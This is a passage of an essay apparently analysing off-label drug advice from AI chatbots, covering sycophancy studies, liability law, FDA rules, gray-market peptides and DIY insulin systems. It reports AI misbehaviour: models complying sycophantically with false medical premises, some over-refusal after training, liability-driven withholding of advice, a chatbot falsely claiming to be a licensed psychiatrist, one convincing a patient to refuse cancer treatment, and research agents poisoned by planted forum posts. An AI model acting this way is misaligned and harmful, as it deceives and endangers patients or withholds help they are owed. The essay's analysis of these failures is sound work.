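An earlier experiment helps separate sycophancy from ignorance. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. They made requests that treated the two names as different drugs, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers told these models that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, both refused 94% of the time and gave the right reason.

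Training on 300 examples of refusals also helped. The small model GPT-4o-mini went from rejecting 12 of 100 false requests about cancer drugs to rejecting all of them. It also became somewhat too cautious, complying with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. The models in this experiment are old, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without teaching a model any new medical facts.

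The danger in off-label advice is that a user talks the advisor out of a caveat. Someone who wants metformin might say that their kidneys are fine, that a friend takes it without trouble, and that the warnings are for old people. None of this replaces a kidney test, and a good advisor would still ask for one five turns into the conversation.

### Whether people notice mistakes

An advisor's mistakes would matter less if people could spot them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from an online service where doctors answer patients, and had an AI model answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. The researchers then showed a selection of answers from the doctors and the AI to 300 members of the public, in three experiments.

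Participants identified the source of an answer correctly about half the time, no better than chance. They rated the less accurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. The AI answers were short and came from a much older model. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and might have read more carefully if their own health had been at stake. Newer models make fewer errors, but the public may find those errors no easier to spot.

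Etkin and Joralemon describe an earlier study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a blood pressure drug. ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction. Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, and the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. A pharmacist would probably catch this error, but a patient with both drugs at home would have no reason to doubt the answer.

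Misplaced trust can also turn people against a treatment they need. Manoranjan and colleagues describe an elderly man with chronic leukaemia who became convinced in 2025, through conversations with an AI system, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors whose study the AI had cited, and they told him the AI was wrong. The man still refused treatment until it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

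### Accepted uses and new proposals

To recommend metformin for prediabetes, an advisor has to recall a use that doctors have already tested and debated. Proposing a use that nobody has tried is much riskier, because the advisor has no guideline or trial to check the idea against.

Researchers have built AI systems to propose uses for drugs outside their approval. TxGNN, which a team at Harvard introduced in 2024, was trained on the biomedical knowledge graph PrimeKG and ranks nearly 8,000 drugs as possible treatments for about 17,000 diseases. Its rankings tended to agree with off-label prescriptions that doctors at a large New York health system had written. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but doctors write many off-label prescriptions without good evidence, so it doesn't show that the treatments work.

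False leads are almost unavoidable because there are so many possible pairs of drugs and diseases. Eight thousand drugs and 17,000 diseases give about 136 million pairs. Suppose 10,000 of those pairs are useful treatments, and a system finds 9,000 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 of the rest. It would produce about 136,000 false leads, and only 6% of its suggestions would be useful treatments. The list would be valuable to a laboratory that can test the best candidates, but much less so to a patient choosing a treatment.

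The best-known success is baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, used its AI-assisted database of medical research to look for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19. They wanted one that would make it harder for the virus to enter cells and would reduce inflammation. Several candidates were cancer drugs with serious side effects, so the researchers chose baricitinib.

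Laboratory work and studies of small groups of patients came next, followed by large randomised trials. In a US trial of 1,033 hospital patients who all received the antiviral remdesivir, those also given baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for those given a placebo. In the British RECOVERY trial of more than 8,000 patients, 12% of those given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those on usual care. The FDA authorised baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020 and approved it for certain hospital patients in May 2022. The trials confirmed that the drug helped patients, but they did not test whether it kept the virus out of cells, which was part of the reasoning behind the proposal.

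Some proposals reach a patient with far fewer checks. One man with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, was too ill for the stem cell transplant he needed. An AI model used by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had suggested an untested combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids. The physician David Fajgenbaum passed the suggestion on, and the patient's doctor agreed to try it. The patient improved enough to have the transplant and went into remission. Two doctors had considered the idea and one was monitoring him, but there was no trial. A single recovery can't show how often the combination would work, and similar attempts that fail are less likely to make the news.

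Researchers can use health records to check a proposed new use for a drug before running a trial. *A survey of using EHR as real-world evidence* (2025) covers using these records to discover and validate new uses for drugs. For example, researchers can look at whether people who already take a drug for one condition develop another less often. The survey cites a study that simulated adding proposed COVID-19 drugs to patients' existing prescriptions, to estimate the risk of side effects before anyone took the combination. Comparisons based on health records have the same weakness as the Quebec study of side effects, since patients who take a drug differ from those who don't.

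A general chatbot can make a new proposal in seconds, without any of these checks. Its reasoning may sound as good as the case for baricitinib did in February 2020, but the drugs borrowed from other cancers in the Australian study also had a plausible rationale and did not help patients live longer. If someone with no good options left asks about such an idea, the advisor can say it is untested and help them look for a trial.

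## What the law permits and who pays for harm

US law lets doctors prescribe drugs off-label but restricts how manufacturers promote such uses. An AI advisor is usually neither a doctor nor a manufacturer, and no federal law specifically forbids it from telling someone with prediabetes about off-label metformin. But software that advises patients on treatment can count as a medical device, states restrict unlicensed medical practice, and a federal court has let a family sue a chatbot company under product liability law.

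### What doctors and manufacturers may do

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the US Supreme Court called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's task of regulating products without interfering in medical practice. The case, like *Alvarez v. Smith*, arose from bone screws that surgeons had put into patients' spines. The patients sued a consultant for allegedly helping the manufacturer mislead the FDA. The Court rejected the claim because policing fraud on the FDA is the agency's job. It also worried that such lawsuits would discourage companies from seeking clearance for devices with useful off-label applications.

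Manufacturers have less freedom because the law treats a drug as misbranded if its label lacks adequate directions for a use the manufacturer intends. If a company tells doctors that its epilepsy drug relieves back pain, prosecutors can present this as evidence that the company intends the drug for back pain. The label has no directions for that use, so selling the drug for it is a federal crime. The crime is the sale, not the speech, as a constitutional scholar explains in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Constitutional Scholar Explains How First Amendment Applies to Drug and Device Promotion* (2017).

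Courts have limited prosecutions for off-label promotion. A jury convicted Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, after he promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem to a doctor for unapproved uses. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction, holding that the government could not prosecute manufacturers or their representatives simply for truthful speech promoting a lawful off-label use. The decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it did not stop prosecutors from using speech as evidence of a company's intent. In 2015 a New York judge relied on it in ruling for Amarin, which wanted to tell doctors about an unapproved use of its heart drug Vascepa.

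The FDA still defends its restrictions. Citeline's *First Amendment Does Not Block Off-Label Enforcement Actions, FDA Reiterates* reports on a memo in which the agency argues that newer rulings and studies of side effects from off-label use support them. Caronia and Amarin were both addressing doctors, and *Off-Label “Promotion” May Not Be Merely* (2016) argues that courts in these cases have tended to ignore the listener's role. The listener matters for chatbots because a patient is less able than a doctor to judge a claim about an unapproved use.

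In January 2025 the FDA finalised guidance on what companies may tell health professionals about unapproved uses. According to McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*, a company should rely on scientifically sound publications, state that the FDA has not approved the use, and keep the information separate from its advertising. The policy does not cover communications that use jingles, gifts or celebrity endorsements. According to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*, the FDA does not intend to treat a communication that follows the guidance "standing alone as evidence of a new intended use". The policy covers only communications to professionals who prescribe or administer the products, so it does not protect a manufacturer for a chatbot that tells patients about off-label uses.

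### Whether promotion law reaches an AI developer

The 2025 guidance applies to "firms", which include manufacturers, packers, distributors and anyone communicating on their behalf. A developer with no commercial tie to a drug's manufacturer isn't one of these. It sells no metformin, so its chatbot's answer can't show that it intends to sell metformin for prediabetes. Lopez-Martinez's statement that off-label promotion is illegal therefore doesn't apply to independent developers. If the government tried to extend the ban to them, they could argue that they have a stronger free-speech defense than Caronia did, since they don't profit from the drug.

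Lopez-Martinez considered a different setting, an online shop whose chatbot answers questions about medicines. A company that distributes prazosin and also recommends it for nightmares stands to profit from the sale, and the same answer could create more legal risk for it than for OpenAI.

| Who runs the chatbot | Tie to the drug | Probable position under promotion law |
|---|---|---|
| An independent developer | None | Outside the ban |
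| An online seller of medicines | Profits from the sale | Uncertain; at risk if it counts as a distributor |
| The drug's manufacturer | Makes and sells it | Within the ban, especially when it addresses patients |
| A developer paid to recommend the drug | Communicates for the manufacturer | Probably within the ban, and possibly a kickback |

If a manufacturer paid an independent developer, the developer's legal position would change because it would arguably be speaking for the manufacturer. Separate laws make it a crime to accept payment for recommending products that federal health programmes cover. Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software, paid $145 million in 2020 to settle criminal and civil cases brought under existing laws. It admitted taking money from an opioid company for software alerts designed to influence doctors' prescribing.

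Ordinary advertising beside an answer is harder to classify. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence answers or appear near health topics during the test. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* reports that in April 2026 the company relaxed its ad placement rules, which had excluded all medical, legal and financial advice, but still keeps advertisements out of personal health conversations. OpenEvidence, the AI tool for clinicians, depends on advertising and says its advertising and answering systems are fully unconnected. This separation matters because the Mount Sinai experiment showed that a drug advertisement placed in a model's input can change its recommendation. An advertiser that knowingly paid for this effect would come close to buying the recommendation.

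Companies have little official help in drawing these lines. In RAPS's *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising*, Cober, a former official who spent eight years in the FDA office that oversees drug promotion, said the agency has no guideline on using AI in promotion.

### How malpractice law treats off-label prescribing

Prescribing off-label is not negligent in itself. An injured patient generally has to show that a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have acted differently, and that the difference caused the injury. Most courts admit the label as evidence but don't treat it as decisive, though some have given it more weight. In 1970 Minnesota's supreme court held that if medical testimony showed that departing from a manufacturer's instructions had caused the harm, the departure could be enough to establish negligence unless the doctor justified it.

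A doctor who prescribes metformin off-label to a heavy 40-year-old with prediabetes can cite the American Diabetes Association's guidelines in defense. Giving the drug to someone with severe kidney failure would be very hard to defend, even for type 2 diabetes, its approved use. Many courts also protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of the profession, so an off-label treatment doesn't have to be the most common one.

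Malpractice law gives doctors a reason to treat AI advice cautiously. Suppose an AI tool recommends an unusual off-label drug instead of the standard treatment. A doctor who follows the advice may be liable for departing from the standard of care if the patient is injured. A doctor who ignores it and gives the standard treatment is usually not liable for a bad outcome, even if the AI was right. AI advice therefore protects doctors legally mainly when it confirms what they would have done anyway.

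Jurors may be more forgiving than this account suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 people versions of a case in which a patient was injured, and asked how reasonable the doctor had been. Participants tended to accept a doctor's decision to follow an AI tool's non-standard advice. But judges and expert witnesses filter jurors' intuitions, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury.

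Etkin and Joralemon think patients' use of chatbots could also create a new duty for doctors. If doctors can foresee that patients will take medication advice from AI, failing to ask about it may eventually count as negligence. They cite an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, in which 30% believed that most patients use AI but 29% had never had a patient mention it. Doctors must already ask what patients are taking, but that may not reveal that someone has stopped a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice or plans to start taking their spouse's metformin.

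### The FDA's guidance on decision support software

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, which may have to go through the agency before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted certain clinical decision support software, meaning software that gives treatment or diagnostic recommendations to health professionals. The agency's current interpretation, issued in January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), requires exempt software to meet four criteria:

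1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

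In one of the FDA's examples, exempt software gives doctors recommendations on a prescription drug that are "consistent with the current version of the drug's FDA-approved labeling". In others, the software lists "FDA-approved" treatments for asthma or a particular cancer. A developer who read only these examples might conclude that the exemption doesn't cover off-label recommendations.

Other FDA examples rely on guidelines instead, such as a program that lists treatments for heart failure according to the stage of the disease and clinical guidelines. A program that followed the guidelines would include bisoprolol, which is off-label for heart failure in the US. The FDA doesn't comment on this. It also describes software that responds to a prediabetes diagnosis by suggesting more frequent visits or a specialist, but gives no example of such software suggesting metformin.

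The guidance contains no explicit rule on off-label recommendations. The four criteria don't require a recommended use to be on the label, and the FDA accepts guidelines and peer-reviewed research among its "well-understood and accepted sources". A tool that recommended metformin to doctors based on diabetes guidelines, and showed its reasoning, would therefore have a good argument for the exemption, and a better one than a tool that proposed an untested drug because of a pattern in a database. The guidance also doesn't address the labelling rules for software distributed by or on behalf of a drug company, so the exemption doesn't let manufacturers avoid promotion law.

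The January version is more lenient than the 2022 one about software that recommends a single treatment. The law firm Covington says the earlier version in effect pushed developers to offer a list even when only one option made sense. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against a single recommendation if it is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. But the agency doesn't explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. For prediabetes, where a lifestyle programme works better than metformin on average, a list is the safer design.

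The exemption does not cover a chatbot that advises the public. It covers recommendations to health professionals, and the FDA writes that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". This applies whether or not the recommended use is approved. A chatbot that suggested metformin to someone with type 2 diabetes would meet the definition, as would one that suggested it for prediabetes.

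### Why general chatbots remain outside enforcement

The FDA may not act even when a program meets the definition of a device. The agency has long chosen not to enforce device rules against many low-risk programs, and it has not brought general chatbots under its rules. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots "don't currently fall under the FDA's purview".

The legal argument for leaving general-purpose chatbots unregulated depends on intended use. *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* (Klasmeier, 2023) explains that intended use determines both whether the FDA regulates a product as a drug or device and how far a manufacturer is liable for off-label promotion. OpenAI can argue that it built ChatGPT to answer all kinds of questions, as a search engine does, and that some users happen to ask about medicine. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, OpenAI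 stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* disputes this defence. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile point out that the FDA can look beyond marketing to a product's design and the company's knowledge of how people use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their illnesses, and a product that reads their health records makes such questions easier to ask. The argument is persuasive for ChatGPT Health but weaker for a general chatbot with no medical features, because if knowledge of medical use were enough on its own, web search engines might be medical devices too.

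In Payne (2026), *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, legal scholar Chris Robertson of Boston University accuses the FDA of giving companies "carte blanche" even though Congress has given it authority to act. The FDA declined to tell Payne whether chatbots that act as doctors fall under federal regulation.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on a possible approach to generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that rates software by how strongly it directs action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and telling someone how to adjust their insulin ranks high. Advice to patients may rank higher because they are less able to check it. The grid does not directly rate whether the recommended use is approved, though approval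 could indirectly affect the likely harm.

Under the FDA's proposal, a chatbot that says "take metformin" would be giving an equally directive answer if it added "talk to your doctor", though "some doctors prescribe metformin for prediabetes" might qualify as general information. Reviewers would also count excessive refusal as a failure and sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, so an advisor that avoided every difficult question would not automatically pass. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is concerned about conversations that begin with general information and grow more directive, which a test of single answers would miss.

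FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* offers ideas for discussion. It states that it proposes no change in policy and doesn't settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could take months or years and that the FDA hasn't explained which AI functions count as devices. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

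### Who pays for harm to patients

Without clear federal rules, lawsuits will probably decide much of what developers owe. Etkin and Joralemon begin with the learned intermediary rule, which courts developed for prescription drugs. A manufacturer normally has to warn users about a product's dangers, but a prescription drug's manufacturer can meet that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can explain the risks. If the doctor doesn't pass on the warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor, under malpractice or informed consent law.

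The rule could protect an AI developer in the same way when its software advises a doctor. Suppose a hospital's program suggests olanzapine for an agitated patient with dementia and warns that the drug raises the risk of death. The psychiatrist decides whether to prescribe it and what to tell the family. If the psychiatrist doesn't pass on the warning, the developer can argue that the psychiatrist was the right person to warn. The protection covers only claims about missing warnings, so a patient could still argue that the program was defective. Some scholars also doubt that a doctor can meaningfully check software whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

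When a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no doctor between them, so the reason for the protection disappears and the developer may owe the patient warnings. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether courts will impose that duty through negligence, strict product liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness) or some other theory.

Metformin fits neither situation neatly. The chatbot advises the patient, but the patient normally needs a prescription. If a doctor prescribes metformin without checking the patient's kidneys, the developer could argue that the doctor's independent mistake caused the harm. It could not argue this if the patient took a spouse's tablets without seeing a doctor. A developer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to tell people to see a doctor before starting the drug.

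An important early ruling came from a case unrelated to medicines, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, despite the company's disclaimers, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

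The distinction between design and ideas would be hard to apply to medical advice. Suppose a chatbot recommends metformin to someone with failing kidneys. The patient could blame the design, claiming that the developer should have made the chatbot ask about kidney disease first. The developer could reply that the patient is objecting to a sentence about metformin, as a reader might object to a medical book. Both descriptions are plausible because the chatbot's design produces its sentences.

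Plaintiffs have since brought similar claims against OpenAI, starting with a wrongful-death case in San Francisco in August 2025. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them.

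FDA approval can also affect liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of device approval blocks many injury claims under state law. The easier clearance that most AI devices receive generally doesn't give this protection. A developer that put its medical advisor through full approval might therefore face fewer lawsuits, while one that stays outside the FDA's system avoids the agency's requirements but remains exposed to those claims.

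### State licensing laws and the Utah pilot

States decide who may practise medicine, and several have begun applying their rules to AI. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* lists California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah among the states that restrict or prohibit unlicensed mental health services. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. A chatbot that discusses prazosin for nightmares may be more likely to fall under these laws than one that discusses metformin. Whether the use is on-label would make no obvious difference, because the laws concern the service and who provides it.

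The clearest cases involve chatbots that claim to be licensed. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over "Emilie", a character on its site that had exchanged about 45,000 messages with users. According to Payne, when a state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad and tired, it suggested that he might be depressed, claimed to be a psychiatrist, and gave a false licence number. The company replied that users create the characters, and that disclaimers in every chat identify them as fiction. Kentucky's attorney general had already sued the company in January, partly over chatbots that called themselves licensed mental health professionals.

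An advisor can avoid this problem by never claiming a licence, but that may not be enough if a court decides that giving personalised treatment advice is itself practising medicine. The Florida suit against OpenAI could test that broader theory.

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026 the state's AI office let a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluate patients and renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Utah can suspend some of its laws for such experiments. The state argued that not taking prescribed medicines is a major cause of poor health, and that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity.

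Utah's medical licensing board demanded in April that the state stop the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. It also said the state had not consulted it. The state refused, replying that it had sought doctors' input and that a doctor oversees renewals in the first phase.

The board is right that a renewal can be a medical decision. For example, someone who has taken metformin safely for years may have since developed kidney disease. But a renewal is a smaller step than a new off-label recommendation, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already tried it. The pilot's results could show whether an AI system reliably notices when a patient's circumstances have changed, but they would provide little evidence about whether it can choose a new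 treatment.

Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy, told Payne that the state's permission does not affect federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks the state and Doctronic were probably not complying with federal device law.

### The European Union and Britain

European and British law prohibit advertising prescription medicines to the public, even for approved uses, whereas the US allows it. A drug company that paid for a chatbot to recommend metformin to patients in Britain or France would risk breaking the law even if the recommendation matched the label. As in the US, an independent answer that nobody has paid for is much harder to describe as advertising.

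Under both systems, regulation also depends on what a manufacturer intends its software to do. EU device law has no exemption as broad as the American one for software that advises doctors, and it generally places software that informs treatment decisions above the lowest risk class. Britain's MHRA has taken the view that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A developer that advertised the model as a source of medical advice could not rely on that view.

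The larger difference is in liability. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. But EU legislators stated that information is not a product, so a dispute over a chatbot's medical advice could raise the same problem as *Garcia*. Britain still relies mainly on a 1987 statute that predates the spread of consumer software and is under review by the Law Commission.

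British licensing law is looser in one respect. Pretending to be a registered doctor is an offence, but Britain has no general ban on giving medical advice without being one. Emilie's false credentials would be a problem there too, but a chatbot that openly presented itself as an AI system would face less risk under licensing law than in many American states.

### Why silence is safer for developers

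In all these systems, an injured user can more easily sue over bad advice than over missing advice. If a chatbot recommends metformin to someone with kidney failure who then develops lactic acidosis, the conversation is on record and a doctor can explain how the drug caused the illness. Someone who develops diabetes after a chatbot failed to mention metformin will probably never learn that it was an option. Even if they do, they must prove that they were owed a complete answer, that they would have asked for the drug, and that a doctor would have prescribed it.

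They would also have trouble proving that metformin would have helped. Suppose again that 30 people develop diabetes without the drug, and that it would have prevented or delayed about nine of those cases. Nobody could tell which nine, so each person could show only about a 30% chance that the drug would have helped them. In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the probability is more than 50%. All 30 could therefore lose, although the omission harmed about nine of them. Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, but they developed that rule for doctors, who have an established duty to their patients.

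Liability for harm gives developers a reason to say too little. Suppose that recommending a drug to 10,000 users would produce health benefits worth $1 million and harm worth $200,000. The users would gain a net $800,000. If a court made the developer pay for the harm, the developer would lose $200,000 and receive little of the benefit. These figures are invented, but the imbalance resembles the one Tabarrok describes at the FDA, where officials take the blame for harmful drugs but rarely for delayed ones.

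Developers also have reasons to be helpful. People may abandon a chatbot that answers every medical question with a referral, and withholding advice can carry legal risk too. A company could be sued if its chatbot fails to send someone with chest pain to hospital, because the danger is obvious and the harm follows quickly. The imbalance between the legal risks of giving and withholding advice is greatest for options like metformin, whose benefits are gradual and statistical.

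It is less clear that fear of lawsuits explains how current models behave. Flathers and colleagues found that models named off-label drugs for OCD far more often to clinicians than to patients, which is what a developer relying on the learned intermediary rule would want. But there are also medical reasons for this pattern, since these are second-line drugs and clinicians can use more detail. Other findings fit the legal explanation poorly. Most models told patients about lisdexamfetamine as soon as the patients asked about medication, and few answers included a disclaimer. The model that used disclaimers most came from Alibaba, a Chinese company that is probably less exposed to American lawsuits than OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers' internal instructions and training data would be better evidence of their motives than the models' answers.

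Even if liability explains the caution, a company's risk of being sued isn't a medical reason to keep an option from a patient, who needs to know what the drug might do for them. A legal prohibition would be a stronger reason to defer, but current US law has no general ban on mentioning off-label uses. Liability is a better reason to give the advice carefully. A developer that might have to pay for a case of lactic acidosis has good reason to make its advisor ask about kidney disease and warn people against taking someone else's tablets.

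Legislators could reduce the imbalance by protecting developers from liability when their advisors follow a recognised guideline or compendium, disclose that a use is off-label and ask about the main contraindications. Malpractice law already gives doctors similar protection when they follow accepted practice. Such a rule would reduce the legal risk of recommending metformin for prediabetes without encouraging speculative treatments. It would also leave some injured patients without compensation from the developer, so legislators would have to decide whether a public fund, an insurer or the patients should bear the cost of those injuries.

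## Unapproved products, unlicensed practice and forbidden uses

Legal protection tied to guidelines and compendia would suit metformin, because an off-label drug still comes from a regulated factory and needs a prescription, which a doctor can legally write. People also ask AI advisors about options that don't meet one or more of these conditions. They may want to inject a peptide from a website, run an insulin pump with free software, answer a lawsuit without a lawyer, or spray a crop with a pesticide whose label doesn't list that crop. Good evidence can justify recommending some of these options, but not those where nobody knows what is in the product or where the risk falls on other people.

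### Peptides from the gray market

Peptides have the same building blocks as proteins but are smaller. The FDA has approved dozens of them as drugs, including insulin and the GLP-1 weight-loss medicines. It hasn't approved the peptide BPC-157, which influencers promote for muscle injuries and gut problems and websites sell for "research use only". Studies in mice suggest it helps muscles heal (Maxmen, 2026, *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them*). According to the review *From Regeneration to Analgesia*, a single research group produced much of the evidence, and randomised trials in humans are lacking.

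BPC-157 has never been through approval trials like those that guide off-label prescribing, so an advisor has no established dose to start from.

Buyers can't be sure what they are injecting either. *Evaluation of Research Grade Peptides Marketed Directly to Consumers Reveals Extensive Variability* (Mendias and Awan, 2026) analysed test results for 6,441 samples of 14 peptides. Its more lenient standard, meant to resemble the one for drugs that pharmacies prepare to order, required 90% to 110% of the labelled amount and at least 98% purity, and 41.6% of samples failed it. Under a stricter standard, closer to that for factory-made drugs, 71.1% failed. The laboratory didn't find the stated peptide in 156 samples.

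The laboratory also tested 243 samples for endotoxin, a bacterial residue that can cause fever and, in large amounts, shock. It found measurable but low levels in 36. Consumers and sellers chose which samples to submit, so the failure rate across the market could be higher or lower.

Even careful advice can be wrong when a product's contents are uncertain. If a vial labelled 5 mg holds 15 mg, a user who follows correctly calculated instructions will take three times the intended dose. Reports of harm are also hard to interpret. Dylan Meetze told Maxmen that he had fatigue and anxiety for months after using BPC-157 as a nasal spray for three days. The cause might have been the peptide, a contaminant or something unrelated.

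EMARKETER's *1 in 7 peptide users buy from social media sellers* reports a survey in which 76% of peptide users had asked an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for dosing or mixing instructions. The sample included people taking prescription GLP-1 drugs, whose labels answer such questions. The survey of 1,000 Americans came from Sunlight.com, according to Chain Drug Review's *Buying outside the pharmacy*. Sunlight.com is a telehealth business that offers weight-loss care and so competes with gray-market sellers. The published figures don't cover what the AI tools told users or whether the answers were any good.

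Those answers may also rest on poor sources. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that posts planted on public forums could lead AI research tools to recommend a supplement that doesn't exist.

Since 28 October 2026, a more controlled supply has been possible in the United States. Steinzor (2026), in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*, explains that the US health department does not intend to act against licensed pharmacies and doctors that compound (prepare to order) BPC-157 and five other unapproved peptides. The policy came from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., not the FDA. A panel of FDA advisers had narrowly supported the change in July, but half of its 12 voting members represent companies that offer peptide treatments, according to UCHealth's *Peptides benefits risks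 and FDA concerns*. Gounder (2026), in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof*, reports that the FDA's own scientists opposed the change.

Douglas (2026), a pharmacist who sells these peptides, defends the policy in *People are injecting ‘research use only’ peptides from random websites*. He argues that people will use the peptides regardless and are safer with a supplier who can trace the ingredients. The policy requires registered manufacturers and tests of the ingredients' identity, purity and potency. Gounder, a physician, objects that the policy requires few checks on the finished vial. Douglas is probably right that a pharmacy is safer than an anonymous website, but greater purity doesn't make BPC-157 more likely to heal a tendon. An advisor that said only that the government now allows the peptide would be accurate but would still mislead many people.

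According to Undark (2026), Kennedy's broader view is that people should educate themselves about unproven treatments and then decide. That is a reason for an advisor to answer questions about BPC-157 honestly, but not to recommend the peptide. Buyers also can't learn what is in a particular vial by reading. If someone hasn't started taking BPC-157, an advisor should say that nobody has shown it to work in people and advise against buying it online.

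### Insulin systems that patients built themselves

Self-built insulin systems are a better case for going outside official approval. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day. Too little lets their blood sugar rise, and too much can make it fall dangerously low. Some patients connected a commercial glucose sensor to a commercial insulin pump and used free phone software to adjust the dose automatically. The parts came from regulated manufacturers, but the manufacturers hadn't approved this use, and no regulator had reviewed the software. The Hospitalist reports that in 2019 the FDA warned against using unapproved devices or algorithms of this kind.

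*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* reports a later randomised trial of one of these systems. Researchers in New Zealand assigned 97 children and adults to either the open-source system or a pump and sensor that did not communicate with each other. The main measure was the share of time each patient's blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial. According to Drug Topics' *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery Systems May Lead to Glycemic Control Improvement*, that share was 14 percentage points higher with the automated system, or about three hours and 20 minutes more each day. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar.

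In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that grew out of another patient-built program. The clearance did not cover the software in the New Zealand trial or the systems people had assembled at home, but it does show that patients can develop something a regulator later accepts. A label-only advisor would have had to leave these systems out for several years while thousands of people were using them.

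Because researchers supplied the equipment, the trial provides little evidence of how often people make mistakes when they install the software alone at home. Doctors who prescribe the insulin may never have seen the program that controls its delivery. A commentary reported in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) points out that unapproved systems depend on clinicians who are willing to learn about them and support their patients.

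An AI advisor could reasonably tell someone about the trial, and should also mention the automated systems that regulators have since cleared, which give most people the same kind of help without home assembly. It should be more careful when a user wants to change the settings on a self-built system, because a wrong setting can deliver too much insulin within hours, perhaps while the person is asleep. The advisor can explain what a setting does, but a clinician who knows the patient's history should check the new value.

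### Competent legal advice without a licence

The insulin trial could show that an unapproved system worked, but in law, showing that unlicensed advice is good may not be enough, as the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) illustrates. According to the opinion, debt collection accounts for about a quarter of lawsuits in New York, and 70% to 90% of the people sued never respond. They lose by default, even if they don't owe the money.

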